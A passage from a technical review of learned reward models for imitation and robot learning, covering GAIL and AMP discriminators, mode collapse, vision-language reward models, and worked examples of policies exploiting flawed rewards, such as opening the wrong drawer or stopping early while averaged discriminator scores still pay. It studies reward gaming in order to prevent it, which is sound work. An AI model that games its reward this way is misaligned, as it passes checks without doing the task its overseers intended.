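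The irrelevant difference can also be in the actions rather than the images. In *KlaskTron-IL*, the expert's commands never exceeded 0.2 metres per second, while the GAIL agent issued commands at its limit of 1.0 on 99.65% of steps. *KlaskTron-IL* suggests that the discriminator may have told the two apart by the size of their actions alone, but does not show that this caused the agent's poor play. The explanation is doubtful because the discriminator's accuracy was low, and such a large difference should have let it tell them apart almost perfectly.

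In *TAD*, Zhu and Wang (2026) trained a large robot model that turns camera images and written instructions into actions. When the discriminator received both states and actions, its accuracy approached 0.998 within a few steps, yet the robot succeeded in only 25.4% of trials, compared with 26.2% before training. In the final version, the discriminator receives only the positions of eight joints, and the robot succeeded in 76.6% of trials. The change of input does not explain all of the improvement, because an earlier version with the same input stayed at 26.2%, and success rose only in runs where the policy also had a higher learning rate.

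Reward models outside adversarial imitation can also learn irrelevant differences. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) studies models trained on people's choices between pairs of trajectories. Such a model can learn to reward a feature that merely appears alongside the preferred behaviour, such as the size of a box when the person cared about its colour. The paper's remedy is to have people add a short written reason for each choice.

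Correct labels do not solve the problem either. *CUPID* (2025) describes a real robot that pulls a book from a shelf, using a different motion if another book is stacked on top. In the training data, each motion appeared more often with one background colour, and the horizontal pull appeared mostly with white. The tests used the white background, and the robot tended to fail by pulling horizontally when it should not have. *CUPID* reports that classifiers trained to separate failed states from successful ones appeared to attribute the failures to the stacked book, when the real cause was the white background.

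## Animated characters and legged robots: a separate reward for natural movement

It is easy to write a program that checks whether a simulated character is running north at 3 metres per second, but much harder to write a formula for running the way people do. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021) therefore split the reward in two in their method, Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP). A programmed reward scores the task, and a discriminator scores the style of movement by comparing short clips with motion-capture recordings, without receiving the goal. AMP is now common in animation and in legged robots.

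### The style reward

AMP's discriminator judges pairs of consecutive states. Each state describes how fast the body moves and rotates, the rotation and speed of every joint, and the positions of the hands and feet relative to the body. The discriminator's input does not include actions, because motion capture does not record the forces or commands that produced a movement.

Its output D can be any number. Training pushes D toward 1 for recorded movement and toward −1 for the character's own:

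L(D) = E_recorded[(D − 1)²] + E_character[(D + 1)²] + (w/2) E_recorded[‖∇D‖²].

The last term, with weight w, is a gradient penalty. It discourages D from changing steeply around the recorded movements. The style reward and the total reward are

r_style = max(0, 1 − 0.25 (D − 1)²),

r = 0.5 r_task + 0.5 r_style.

Without the gradient penalty, the best discriminator follows from setting the derivative to zero, as for GAIL. If p_M is the probability of a movement in the recordings and p_C its probability in the character's behaviour, then

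D = (p_M − p_C) / (p_M + p_C).

A movement equally common in the recordings and the policy's behaviour has a D of 0 and earns a reward of 0.75. One that is nine times rarer in the recordings earns 0.19, and one that never occurs there earns nothing. Unlike GAIL's reward, this one cannot exceed 1, whatever the discriminator learns. Its weight is 0.5, so style can contribute at most 0.5 per step.

### Moving in a given direction

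In a task called Target Heading, a humanoid has to move in a given direction at a target speed v*, drawn at random between 1 and 5 metres per second. If v is its speed in that direction, the task reward is

r_task = exp(−0.25 (v* − v)²).

This reward equals 1 at the target speed, 0.78 when the speed is off by 1 metre per second and 0.37 when it is off by 2. It doesn't depend on the character's arms, legs or posture, so a character that hops sideways at the right speed earns as much as one that runs. Peng and colleagues found that characters trained without motion data did about as well on the tasks as those trained with AMP, but their movement was less lifelike.

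With the style reward, the task score depended heavily on the recordings. A score of 1 is the maximum possible.

| Recordings | Target speed (m/s) | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Varied walking and running | 1 to 5 | 0.90 |
| Running only | 1 to 5 | 0.63 |
| Walking only | 1 to 5 | 0.46 |
| Stealthy walk | 1 | 0.89 |
| Zombie walk | 1 | 0.94 |

A walking pace would explain the score for walking recordings. A character that always walked in the right direction at 1.25 metres per second would average 0.50 by the formula above, so the style reward seems to have kept the character near that pace even when the task required a sprint. With varied recordings, the character could change gait to suit the required speed. No one had to match recordings to speeds, because gaits that were fast enough earned more task reward.

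Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) note in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions* that a loosely specified task reward often produces strategies that work in simulation but that a physical robot cannot carry out. Engineers usually prevent this by adding many hand-written terms to the reward. Escontrela and colleagues replaced those terms with a style reward learned from a few seconds of a German Shepherd's movement. The resulting policy worked on a real four-legged robot, which changed gait naturally and used energy efficiently.

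### Why ignoring the goal does little harm

A score computed without the goal cannot detect disobedience, as Blank Conditioning showed in BabyAI. That matters less here because a program, rather than a learned discriminator, computes the task reward. A character that runs naturally but in the wrong direction loses that reward.

The choice of features also removes many of the irrelevant differences that misled the robot-arm discriminators. AMP's discriminator receives no image, and its measurements are relative to the character's body, so it cannot recognise a recording by the room or the direction in which the actor walked. It could still detect differences in the movement itself, such as an actor's habit, but copying such a habit does the animation little harm.

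False negatives are less damaging too, because the task reward still separates success from failure once the character moves exactly like the recordings.

The arrangement also assumes that natural movement is desirable whatever the goal, which is only partly true. For example, standing still is usually natural, but it isn't when a character has been told to turn around.

### When style and task disagree

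Peng and colleagues trained a character to walk in a given direction while raising a hand. It did poorly at raising the hand when it had only recordings of walking, and was worse at following the direction when it had only recordings of waving. It managed both when it had both sets of recordings. However, separate recordings of walking and waving may not include the whole-body pose of someone doing both, so the style reward can penalise the combination that the task requires.

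Whether the task reward or the style reward prevails depends on their weights. Suppose the recordings contain only walking and the target speed is 4 metres per second. The character can walk naturally at 1.25 metres per second, earning 0.15 for the task and 0.75 for style, or sprint in an ungainly way that matches no recording, earning 1 for the task and 0 for style. With equal weights of 0.5, the sprint earns a higher total reward than the walk, 0.50 against 0.45. A small change in the weights, to 0.4 for the task and 0.6 for style, reverses the order, with 0.51 for the walk and 0.40 for the sprint.

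There is no standard balance between the two rewards. Some systems simply add them, and others give the style reward a much smaller weight. *DAMP* (2026), a method for humanoid walking, adjusts the balance during training instead of fixing it in advance.

A discriminator that is too accurate causes a different problem. Diwan (2024), in *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, argues that, early in training, AMP's discriminator soon separates the character from the recordings almost perfectly, so every movement earns nearly the same reward c. The policy update averages the reward multiplied by ∇ log π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. With a constant reward, the average is

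c Σ_a π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) = c ∇ Σ_a π(a | s) = 0,

because probabilities always sum to 1. The style reward then gives the policy no direction in which to improve. Where AMP is only an auxiliary reward, the task reward still works, so the character may learn the task first and in an ugly way.

Diwan also points out that the discriminator learns to separate the recordings from the current policy's movements, not from everything unlike the recordings. Its scores are therefore unreliable for movements the character has just begun to try. In one of Diwan's AMP runs, the character eventually learned a mummy-style walk, but its performance fluctuated widely and had visibly degraded at 16 million training samples.

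### Collapse onto a few movements

Given a large and varied set of recordings, AMP often learns to imitate only a few of them. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this problem, known as mode collapse, which is familiar from generative adversarial networks. They warn that the character may ignore recorded movements that would have suited the task better. *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (2025) describes mode collapse as convergence on a narrow set of movements that reliably fool the discriminator.

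An ideal discriminator would discourage a character from using only one gait, as Blank Conditioning can discourage an agent from always doing the same easy task. If four gaits were equally common in the recordings, a character that used only one would earn a style reward of 0.36, compared with 0.75 for using all four equally. But to learn another gait, the character has to go through clumsy versions that resemble no recording and earn almost no style reward, and the discriminator keeps changing in the meantime.

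In the clearest recent example, *Push the Limit*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a sprinting humanoid robot 1.8 metres tall to stand, turn in place, walk and run. They compared a version with a single discriminator, trained on recordings of all four skills, to a version with a separate discriminator for each skill. Both versions practised the four skills equally often, so a shortage of turning data cannot explain the difference between their simulation results in the table.

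| Behaviour when told to turn in place | Shared discriminator | Separate discriminators |
|---|---|---|
| Turning speed (command: 0.6 rad/s) | 0.08 | 0.59 |
| Time with both feet on the ground | 97% | 32% |
| Foot lifts per second | 0.25 | 2.4 |

In the recordings of turning, both feet are on the ground 33% of the time. The robot with the shared discriminator had almost stopped turning, although it could still stand, walk and run.

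The shared discriminator gave the robot's collapsed stance a score of 0.45, compared with 1.51 for correct turning, so turning properly would still have earned more. But correct standing scored about as well as correct turning. Only the programmed reward for turning speed was higher for turning than for standing, and the difference of about 0.03 per step was too small to teach the robot the necessary footwork. The robot still walked and ran on command because standing still under those commands lost the robot about 0.08 per step in the programmed reward alone.

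### Telling the discriminator which skill to expect

The separate discriminators fix this by making style depend on the command. A simple rule turns the commanded speeds into one of the four skill labels. For example, any forward speed of at least 2 metres per second counts as running. Only the discriminator for the current skill scores the movement and learns from it.

Huang and colleagues gave the task and some safety terms a weight of 0.8 and style a weight of 0.2, and they also halved the style score, so one point of style adds 0.1 to the reward. The turning discriminator scored recordings of turning at 1.38 and recordings of standing 2.8 times lower, at about 0.49. The difference adds 0.09 per step to the original margin of 0.03, for a total of 0.12, which agrees with the 0.10 to 0.12 that they report.

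Separate discriminators also improved the other skills. Distance from the recordings, measured in a way that allows for differences in timing, fell by 28% for walking and 18% for running. But the evidence is limited, since it appears to come from one training run of each version. A larger programmed reward for turning might also have prevented the collapse.

Other recent humanoid projects condition the discriminator on different information:

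- *Towards Adaptive Humanoid Control via Multi-Behavior Distillation and Reinforced Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses one discriminator for ordinary locomotion and another for getting up after a fall. Each judges sequences of five steps.
- *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors* (2026) also separates recovery from locomotion, but its locomotion discriminator receives the commanded speed as a number. It can therefore expect something between a walk and a run at intermediate speeds, where a system with fixed labels has to switch abruptly.
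- *T-GMP* (2026) gives the discriminator a map of the ground's height, because distinct styles of movement can merge under standard AMP when they all serve the same task.

A written description could replace the label or the speed, which would help when there are too many skills to list. But descriptions can overlap, as BabyAI's instructions do. For example, "walk" and "walk slowly" can both fit one recording.

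Conditioning requires someone to sort the recordings by skill, and it leaves each discriminator with fewer of them to learn from. *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* also points out that mode collapse can still happen within a class, so a robot with a running label might learn only one of several recorded ways to run.

A better style reward does not fix a badly chosen task reward. A sprinting humanoid's torso swings from side to side with every stride, so its momentary turning speed is a poor guide to where the robot is going. Huang and colleagues therefore rewarded the direction of travel instead. When told to follow a curve with a radius of 18.6 metres at 6.5 metres per second, the simulated robot followed one with a radius of 24.2 metres. With the usual reward for turning speed and the same style discriminators, the radius was 146.7 metres.

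On a running track, a lighter version of the robot covered 100 metres in 14 seconds, an average of 7.14 metres per second. At higher speeds, its gait drifts from the recordings toward a low crouch and exaggerated arm swings. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of recorded movement at such speeds. The style reward can only penalise the crouch, because the discriminator has no example of a better way to run that fast.

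Some projects have changed what the discriminator judges instead of adding a condition. *ADP* (2026) compares longer windows of data about the robot's dynamics with reference windows, without requiring the robot to follow reference poses. A longer window contains more of a stride's rhythm, which two consecutive states cannot show.

### Letting a discriminator balance the objectives

When a reward has several parts, weighting them is a nuisance. Zhang, Bashkirov and colleagues (2025) replaced the weighted sum with a discriminator in *Physics-Based Motion Imitation with Adversarial Differential Discriminators*. Their method, ADD, is meant to copy a recording exactly, frame by frame, whereas AMP only rewards movement of the same general kind.

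At each step, ADD subtracts the character's features from those of the recording at the same moment. The result is a vector of errors, Δ, with one or more entries for each objective. All the character's error vectors are negative examples. The only positive example is a vector of zeros, which represents perfect performance. The discriminator maximises

log D(0) + E_character[log(1 − D(Δ))] − λ E_character[‖∇D(Δ)‖²],

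where λ sets the strength of the gradient penalty, and the character receives GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D(Δ)).

Without the penalty, the discriminator could output 1 for the zero vector and 0 for everything else, however small the error. A near miss and a fall would then get the same reward. The penalty makes the discriminator's output change gradually, so smaller errors get higher rewards. As the character masters one objective, that part of the error no longer helps the discriminator, which relies more on the errors that remain. In effect, the weights shift toward the harder objectives during training. AMP applies its penalty only to the recordings. In ADD, tracking was better with a penalty on the character's errors, and without any penalty the policies often failed to learn.

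Zhang and colleagues compared ADD with AMP and with DeepMimic, an older method whose reward is a hand-tuned sum of tracking errors. In one test, a simulated humanoid had to imitate a recording while following commands for speed and direction. ADD put the command errors into the same vector as the imitation errors, while AMP and DeepMimic used a separate task reward.

| Method | Position error, run (m) | Velocity error, run (m/s) | Position error, walk (m) | Velocity error, walk (m/s) |
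|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMP | 0.188 | 0.810 | 0.117 | 0.374 |
| DeepMimic | 0.048 | 0.882 | 0.034 | 0.411 |
| ADD | 0.029 | 0.803 | 0.024 | 0.274 |

ADD has the lowest error in every column, although its lead over AMP in following commands while running is tiny. AMP isn't designed to match a particular frame, so its position errors don't fairly measure its quality, and the comparison with DeepMimic is more informative. On a parkour vault over boxes, DeepMimic's characters tripped and then ran in place, with an average position error of 0.223 metres, while ADD's cleared the boxes with an error of 0.030 metres.

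However, automatic balancing can neglect an important error. When simply copying a run, ADD had an average position error of 0.165 metres, compared with DeepMimic's 0.013. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the body's overall position has too few entries in the error vector, only three among many, and that the gradient penalty stops the discriminator from giving them much more emphasis. With a weighted sum, a designer can raise the weight on position directly.

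The same issue appeared on a simulated four-legged robot with 12 objectives. ADD produced longer strides and smoother movement than a hand-tuned reward, but the robot followed the commanded speed slightly less well. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the robot's purpose, which the discriminator has no information about.

ADD can also produce an easier movement than the one in the recording. A character trained to copy a side flip learned to stay standing, and one trained to copy a roll lay down and got up again. Other tracking methods often avoid such shortcuts by ending an episode as soon as the character strays too far from the recording. Zhang and colleagues left this rule out to keep the comparison fair.

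ADD also requires an ideal value for every objective, because its positive example is zero error. This works for a target speed or a recorded pose, but not for a general request to move like a person, which many different movements satisfy. AMP's style reward is therefore still useful for such requests.

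## Robot reward models taught with swapped instructions and cut-off videos

Fake Conditioning tests whether an episode fits its instruction, and the Done Detector tests whether the episode is complete. A single reward model can learn both distinctions and express them in one score. DeepMind's *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) took a step in this direction with agents that followed instructions in a simulated playroom. Auxiliary objectives regularised the agents' discriminator without adding rewards. One objective trained it to recognise whether words and images came from the same episode, using mismatched pairs as negative examples.

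Many current reward models for robots start from a vision-language model, a network that can answer questions about a video after training on large collections of images and text. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two such models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, to score videos of robots at work. They created examples of failure for training by taking videos of successes and either swapping the instruction or cutting the video short.

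### One video, several scores

Most of the videos come from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million demonstrations on 22 kinds of robot. Nearly all of the demonstrations succeed, so they do little to teach a reward model to recognise failure. A second source, RoboArena, contains real successful and failed attempts by robot policies, with progress scores from human evaluators.

Every episode gets a score from 1 to 5 for its final state. A 1 means no relevant change, 2 a small change, 3 good progress with a major requirement unmet, 4 a single minor requirement unmet, and 5 complete success. Lee and colleagues chose this scale after an experiment on three simulated tasks. Policies trained with a learned progress score learned almost as well as those trained with the true reward, but policies trained with a learned yes-or-no judgement did much worse.

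One of their examples is a video of a robot placing a pepper in a pot on a stove. With its own instruction, the video scores 5. The pipeline then looks for instructions that the same video would not fulfil:

1. GPT-5 mini receives one frame per second and describes the scene, the robot's actions and the final state.
2. GPT-5 mini plans instructions for which the video would deserve a 1, 2, 3 or 4.
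3. A small language model, Qwen3 4B, writes one instruction for each score.
4. GPT-5 mini checks the results against the video. If they are inconsistent, the pipeline generates a new set.

The instruction "Clean the pot on the stove" would get the lowest score because the robot did no cleaning, while "Place pepper in the shelf" would get partial credit because the robot did move the pepper.

The pipeline also cuts the original video at early, middle and late points and keeps the instruction. A version that ends with the pepper in the gripper might score 2. GPT-5 mini checks these scores too, which guards against labelling a finished task as unfinished. If the pepper is already in the pot and the arm is only moving away, no score below 5 is correct, so the check should discard the clip.

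The rules for swapped instructions also remove a shortcut present in BabyAI, where a random replacement often named an object missing from the room. Here, the new instruction may mention only visible objects and must not already be satisfied at the start. The model could still learn to recognise swaps by their wording, since an original instruction can earn a 5 and a generated one never does. The prompts specify the style of the original, which should help. One could test for this shortcut by running the trained model on instructions without any video.

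GPT-5 mini both plans and checks the labels, so if it misperceives a scene, its check can miss the error. For the test set, a person therefore reviewed every example and discarded any with an unjustified score. But the reviewer also saw GPT-5 mini's reasoning, which may have influenced some decisions. The final dataset has 45,072 training, 6,232 validation and 2,831 test examples, and no task description appears in more than one of these sets.

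### What the made failures add

Lee and colleagues measure accuracy by mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and correct scores. They trained the 4-billion-parameter model on three versions of the data. The first row of the table shows the model before this training.

| Training data | Error, whole benchmark | Error, RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| RoboArena and successful demonstrations | 1.450 | 0.797 |
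| The same, with swapped instructions | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| The same, with swapped instructions and cut-off videos | 0.845 | 0.806 |

Training without artificial failures made the model less accurate overall than it was before training, probably because every Open X-Embodiment video then had a score of 5 and the model learned to give high scores to any robot outside RoboArena. Adding swapped instructions recovered most of the lost accuracy, but the model improved on its original accuracy only when cut-off videos were added as well. No version used cut-off videos without swapped instructions, so the experiment does not show how much cut-off videos would help on their own.

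Training on artificial failures, however, barely changed the results on RoboArena, where the failures occurred naturally. The failures in the rest of the benchmark come from the same pipeline as the training data. RoboArena supplies 1,000 of the 2,831 test episodes but is only one of 23 subsets that count equally toward the overall error. The drop in overall error from 1.450 to 0.845 therefore mostly reflects better recognition of artificial failures.

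Training on artificial failures may still help with natural ones. All three trained versions had already learned from 7,337 RoboArena episodes on the same type of robot, which may have left little to gain. A more informative test would use natural failures from a robot whose failures in the training data were all artificial.

Fine-tuning reduced the larger model's error from 0.892 to 0.665, the lowest of the 22 models in the benchmark. GPT-5 mini came second with 0.691, but this rank may overstate its accuracy because it had approved the generated labels. On RoboArena, where people assigned the scores, GPT-5 mini's error was 0.862, slightly worse than the larger model's 0.847 before fine-tuning.

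### Learning on a real arm

Lee and colleagues then used the larger model to reward a real WidowX arm. The arm started with a policy trained on demonstrations and practised each of two new tasks for 6,000 steps, or about 86 episodes of the maximum length. It received a reward only at the end of each episode. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
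|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |

The model produced a large improvement on both tasks without any training on them. The comparison with human rewards is less precise. On the drawer task, the difference is two trials. On the monkey task, 10 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true success rate between 27% and 73%.

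Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model for reasoning about robots, made errors that a person would easily catch. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left the drawer closed, and 2 to one that opened it. It also gave 5 to an episode that ended with the monkey still hanging above the towel. Its description of the failed drawer attempt included the gripper closing around the handle and pulling.

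### Natural failures look different

A reward model trained on artificial failures learns only the distinctions built into them. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 114 methods, compares these distinctions with what goes wrong in practice. Swapped instructions train the model to tell tasks apart, but when a robot puts a product in the wrong basket, the instruction is unchanged and a single relation in the scene is wrong.

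ReWiND, another robot reward model, learns from rewound demonstrations to lower its score when a video plays backwards. But real setbacks happen forwards in time and can look different. In a rewound video of a robot placing a cup, the gripper carries the cup back to where it started, whereas when a robot drops a cup, the cup falls and the gripper stays where it is.

Artificial failures can also contain traces of how they were made. The survey warns that an evaluator trained on artificially disturbed robot motions, or on failures generated by a video model, may learn to recognise the artefacts of these methods instead of the failure. Similarly, a model trained on cut-off videos might respond to the abrupt ending, and one trained on rewound videos might respond to motion that looks physically odd.

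Liang and colleagues built RRM-Bench-1K to test reward models on natural failures. It contains 1,117 videos of learned policies attempting 52 tasks on five kinds of robot. Annotators marked when each requirement was met and when it was lost, so the task-state score can fall during an episode. For example, if a robot shelves a book and then knocks the shelf over, the score returns to zero.

The benchmark includes 27 evaluators, some made for robotics and others general-purpose vision-language models. The smaller RoboReward model, one of the 27, did very well at judging whole episodes. Of the 10% of episodes it scored highest, 93% were fully complete, compared with 47% of a random selection. This makes it useful for choosing good recordings to train on.

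It did badly at following an episode as it unfolded. Liang and colleagues gave it longer and longer opening portions of each video and tracked its score. It recognised only 4.4% of the moments when the task state fell, and its score stayed the same on 73% of the steps where the task state changed. Five grades are too coarse to register most changes. The cut-off training videos probably contribute too, because they come from successful demonstrations, in which a longer clip seldom shows less progress than a shorter one.

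Other evaluators were more sensitive, but none followed setbacks reliably. Liang and colleagues built the benchmark around four situations, which caused different kinds of trouble:

- **Motion without effect.** In one video, a robot makes a watering motion without watering the plant. Six of the nine evaluators plotted for this episode kept or raised their scores after the failed attempt.
- **Wrong destinations.** General-purpose models that compared one moment with the next recognised between 4% and 35% of the falls after a misplaced object. When they scored the whole video in sequence, they recognised at most 6%. No specialised evaluator recognised more than half. Drops were easier, presumably because a falling object looks like a setback whatever the instruction.
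- **Conditions achieved and then lost.** Robometer, a reward model trained on both successful and failed episodes, recognised 55% of these falls, and RoboReward recognised none. There were only 66 of them, from seven episodes, so the percentages are rough.
- **A hidden outcome.** Some camera views do not show enough to judge the task. Nearly every evaluator did worse on these views, and none could report that it lacked the evidence. On 22 videos that showed nothing of the task, six of the seven general-purpose models still reported progress at more than half of the steps when they compared one moment with the next.

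A separate test used 34 failed episodes with missing effects or broken requirements. The measure was the share whose final score was at least as high as that of a typical complete episode of the same task. This share ranged from 3% for the evaluator Flora-Rewarder to 72% for the evaluator VLAC-8B.

Elapsed time partly explains these results. In the benchmark, 90% of the changes in task state are increases, so an evaluator that always predicts progress is usually right. Many models are also trained on labels that treat later frames of a demonstration as closer to completion. Giving later frames higher scores also improves results on a popular quality measure, which checks how well scores rise with time in successful videos. A control that uses only elapsed time gets a perfect 1.0 on that measure, and RoboReward gets 0.81.

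When an episode includes a setback or ends unfinished, elapsed time is no longer a good guide to task state. For 17 of the 27 evaluators, scores correlated more closely with elapsed time than with task state in most of the 131 episodes of this kind. For RoboReward, this happened in about 70% of them. The typical difference between the two correlations was small, at most 0.05 for any evaluator, so the results show a general tendency but don't prove that the models merely count frames.

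### When the wrong drawer scores as well as the right one

The survey also cites an experiment in which a policy trains against a reward model with such a blind spot. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. They kept the reward models fixed during training and used the simulator's own data to count how often the robot succeeded, opened the upper drawer instead, or failed in some other way.

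Before this training, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of episodes and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table shows how these rates changed, in percentage points.

| Reward | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator's check of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |

With either learned reward, wrong-drawer failures rose by at least as much as successes, even though all three rewards appeared to work when judged by success rate alone.

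The effect also appeared on a real robot. Policies trained with Robometer in simulation opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of 120 trials, compared with 10.0% for policies trained on the simulator's check. Their success rates were 17.5% and 20.0%, respectively.

To explain the result, Luo and colleagues use a standard formula for a policy that maximises reward but pays a penalty for departing from its initial behaviour. If π₀(τ) is the initial probability of an episode τ and r(τ) is its reward, the best policy is

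π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) exp(r(τ) / β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. When β is large, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward exceeds the average over all episodes. It doesn't have to score higher than success.

Robometer gave successes an average reward of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all episodes 0.32, so the remaining failures must have averaged about 0.18. If, for simplicity, every episode earns the average reward for its outcome and β is 0.5, the formula raises the share of successes from 17% to 30% and that of wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%. The share of other failures, in which the robot mostly accomplished little, shrinks accordingly.

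Those other failures also made Robometer look accurate. If one picks a success and a failure at random from the initial policy's episodes, Robometer gives the success the higher score 85% of the time. This figure is a weighted average over the two kinds of failure:

0.850 ≈ 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914.

Robometer does barely better than chance on wrong-drawer episodes, which make up 17% of the failures. The other 83% are easy to recognise and dominate the average.

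This qualifies a finding by Lee and colleagues, who reported a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of policies trained with it. Accuracy can predict success rates well without revealing a type of failure that training will make more common.

RoboReward gave successes and wrong-drawer failures the same average score, 0.95, even though training with swapped instructions should have taught it to tell one target from another. The rules of its data pipeline suggest one reason. For scores of 3 and 4, a new instruction must keep the original target and can't switch to another object of the same kind. An instruction that named the neighbouring drawer could therefore appear only with a score of 1 or 2, and the suggested example for a 1 is a completely different object. Luo and colleagues recommend training data in which the robot performs the same action on another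 object in the scene.

Luo and colleagues used Robometer to score each episode twice, once with the correct instruction and once with an instruction that named the wrong drawer, then subtracted the second score from the first. The difference still ranked wrong-drawer failures above successes. Robometer appears to detect that a robot is opening a drawer, but not whether it is the drawer the instruction refers to.

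Editing the video worked better. After each simulated episode, the researchers put every object that the instruction did not name back in its starting position and re-rendered the frames for Robometer to score. A robot that had opened only the upper drawer now appeared to have accomplished nothing. Robometer's average score for wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, and training raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. The method requires a simulator during training, but the resulting policies also did well on the real robot.

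The formula can also predict problems before training starts. This requires running the initial policy, labelling its episodes, and comparing the average reward of wrong-object failures with that of the episodes they could replace. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block and ignore a similar cube nearby. The policy chose a cube by its position, so Luo and colleagues compared the rewards for wrong and correct stacks. They predicted a problem in one of three arrangements. Training with Robometer raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two.

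The prediction was correct in all nine studies that tested it, and seven of the nine predictions were made before training. But the studies cover only two tasks, and the check finds only failures that someone has thought to label.

### Which errors do more harm

An untrained vision-language model can be gamed in a simpler way. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) asked such a model whether a simulated robot had fitted a nut onto a peg, and it often answered yes too early. As the policy trained on these answers, its reward rose, but it never completed the task.

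Their remedy, Demo2Reward, uses cut-off demonstrations to improve the question instead of the model. It takes three demonstrations with human labels for success and cuts each one after every frame. A second vision-language model reads some of the mistakes and proposes a more precise instruction. The method keeps the new instruction if it improves

(share of unfinished clips rejected) + 0.01 × (share of finished clips accepted).

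With these weights, avoiding false positives counts a hundred times as much as recognising successes. An instruction that rejects everything would score 1.00, close to the maximum of 1.01, so the method repeats the search ten times and keeps the best result.

On a can-moving task, the reward model given the original instruction accepted every finished clip but also 26.1% of the unfinished ones. With the new instruction, it accepted none of the unfinished clips but only 68.8% of the finished ones. These acceptance rates may be optimistic because they come from the same demonstrations that guided the search. The policy trained with the new instruction still succeeded more often, even though the reward model rejected more of the finished clips.

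The average reward would not have predicted this. If the same rates applied to whole episodes, a success would earn on average 0.74 more than a failure with the original instruction and 0.69 more with the new one. But if a beginner succeeded in 5% of its episodes, only 17% of its rewards would be for real successes with the original instruction, compared with all of them with the new one.

False positives are also rarely random. If the model accepts every video in which the robot has lifted the can, the agent can collect the full reward by lifting it and stopping. A model that misses some successes gives reward less often, but the agent can still get it only by completing the task. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) had already compared the two kinds of error in rewards from vision-language models and concluded that false positives do more damage.

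False negatives can be just as serious when the discriminator keeps training on them, as ordinary GAIL's did in BabyAI. The reward models in these robot experiments stay fixed, but a fixed model that consistently rejected one valid way of doing the task could still do similar harm, because the agent would learn to avoid it.

Gumbsch and colleagues found that Demo2Reward matched a hand-written success check on a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot. After about 100 episodes, its success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction. On four simulated tasks, policies trained with RoboReward achieved no meaningful success, while the vision-language model it is based on solved some of the tasks without fine-tuning. RoboReward had learned from videos of real robots, and its training may not have carried over to simulated images.

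Like the Done Detector, Demo2Reward learns only from demonstrations and their unfinished versions. It can teach a reward model to withhold the reward until the can is in place, but its examples never show a robot putting the wrong object there.

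## Ways to combine the scores: averages, penalties, constraints and vetoes

A classifier that catches unfinished work can still miss a wrong object, so a designer must often combine several scores into one reward. In the BabyAI study, Żołna and colleagues gave the policy the equally weighted average of the discriminators' −log(1 − D) rewards. The Done Detector helped most of their agents under this rule, but averaging doesn't guarantee that gaming lowers an agent's reward.

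### When an average still pays for gaming

In an invented example, an agent finishes the task in an honest episode and gets 0.9 from both the main discriminator and the Done Detector. In a gamed episode, the agent exploits a flaw in the main discriminator and stops before finishing. It gets 0.999 from the main discriminator and 0.1 from the Done Detector.

The honest episode receives 2.30 from each discriminator, so its average is also 2.30. The gamed episode receives 6.91 and 0.11, which average 3.51. Although the Done Detector scores the unfinished episode correctly, the gamed episode's average is still about 50% higher than the honest one's.

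The logarithm causes this. The average of the two rewards equals

−½ log[(1 − D₁)(1 − D₂)],

so it depends on how far each score falls short of 1, with the two shortfalls multiplied together. The product is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for the honest episode and 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009 for the gamed one, and a smaller product means a larger reward. If the scores were independent probabilities, 1 − (1 − D₁)(1 − D₂) would be the chance that at least one of the two properties holds. The average therefore works like an "or", and an episode can earn a lot by satisfying one discriminator extremely well.

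Averaging log D works more like an "and", because the average depends on the product D₁D₂. The honest episode gets −0.11 and the gamed one −1.15. But because log D is never positive, a BabyAI agent could do better by never choosing Done, which earns zero.

Another solution is to cap the reward from any one discriminator, as the small constant in Żołna and colleagues' reward does. If the constant is 0.05, each reward becomes −log(1 − D + 0.05), and the honest episode averages 1.90 while the gamed one averages 1.51. In this example, the honest episode scores higher once the constant exceeds about 0.013. From 0.015 upwards, it scores higher even if the unfinished episode gets a main score of exactly 1. Żołna and colleagues don't give the size of their constant, so it is unclear how much protection it provided.

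Changing the weights can have the same effect. Without the constant, the Done Detector would need more than 68% of the total weight for the honest episode to earn more. Weights and bounds here determine whether a correct auxiliary score deters gaming, just as a small change in weights made the difference between a natural walk and an ungainly sprint in the AMP example.

An average also gives the agent a reason to game the auxiliary discriminator. If the agent finds a quirk that raises the honest episode's Done score from 0.9 to 0.999, the episode's unbounded average doubles to 4.61, although the task was already finished.

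### The same episodes under other rules

The table shows what the two episodes earn under each rule.

| Rule | Honest episode | Gamed episode |
|---|---|---|
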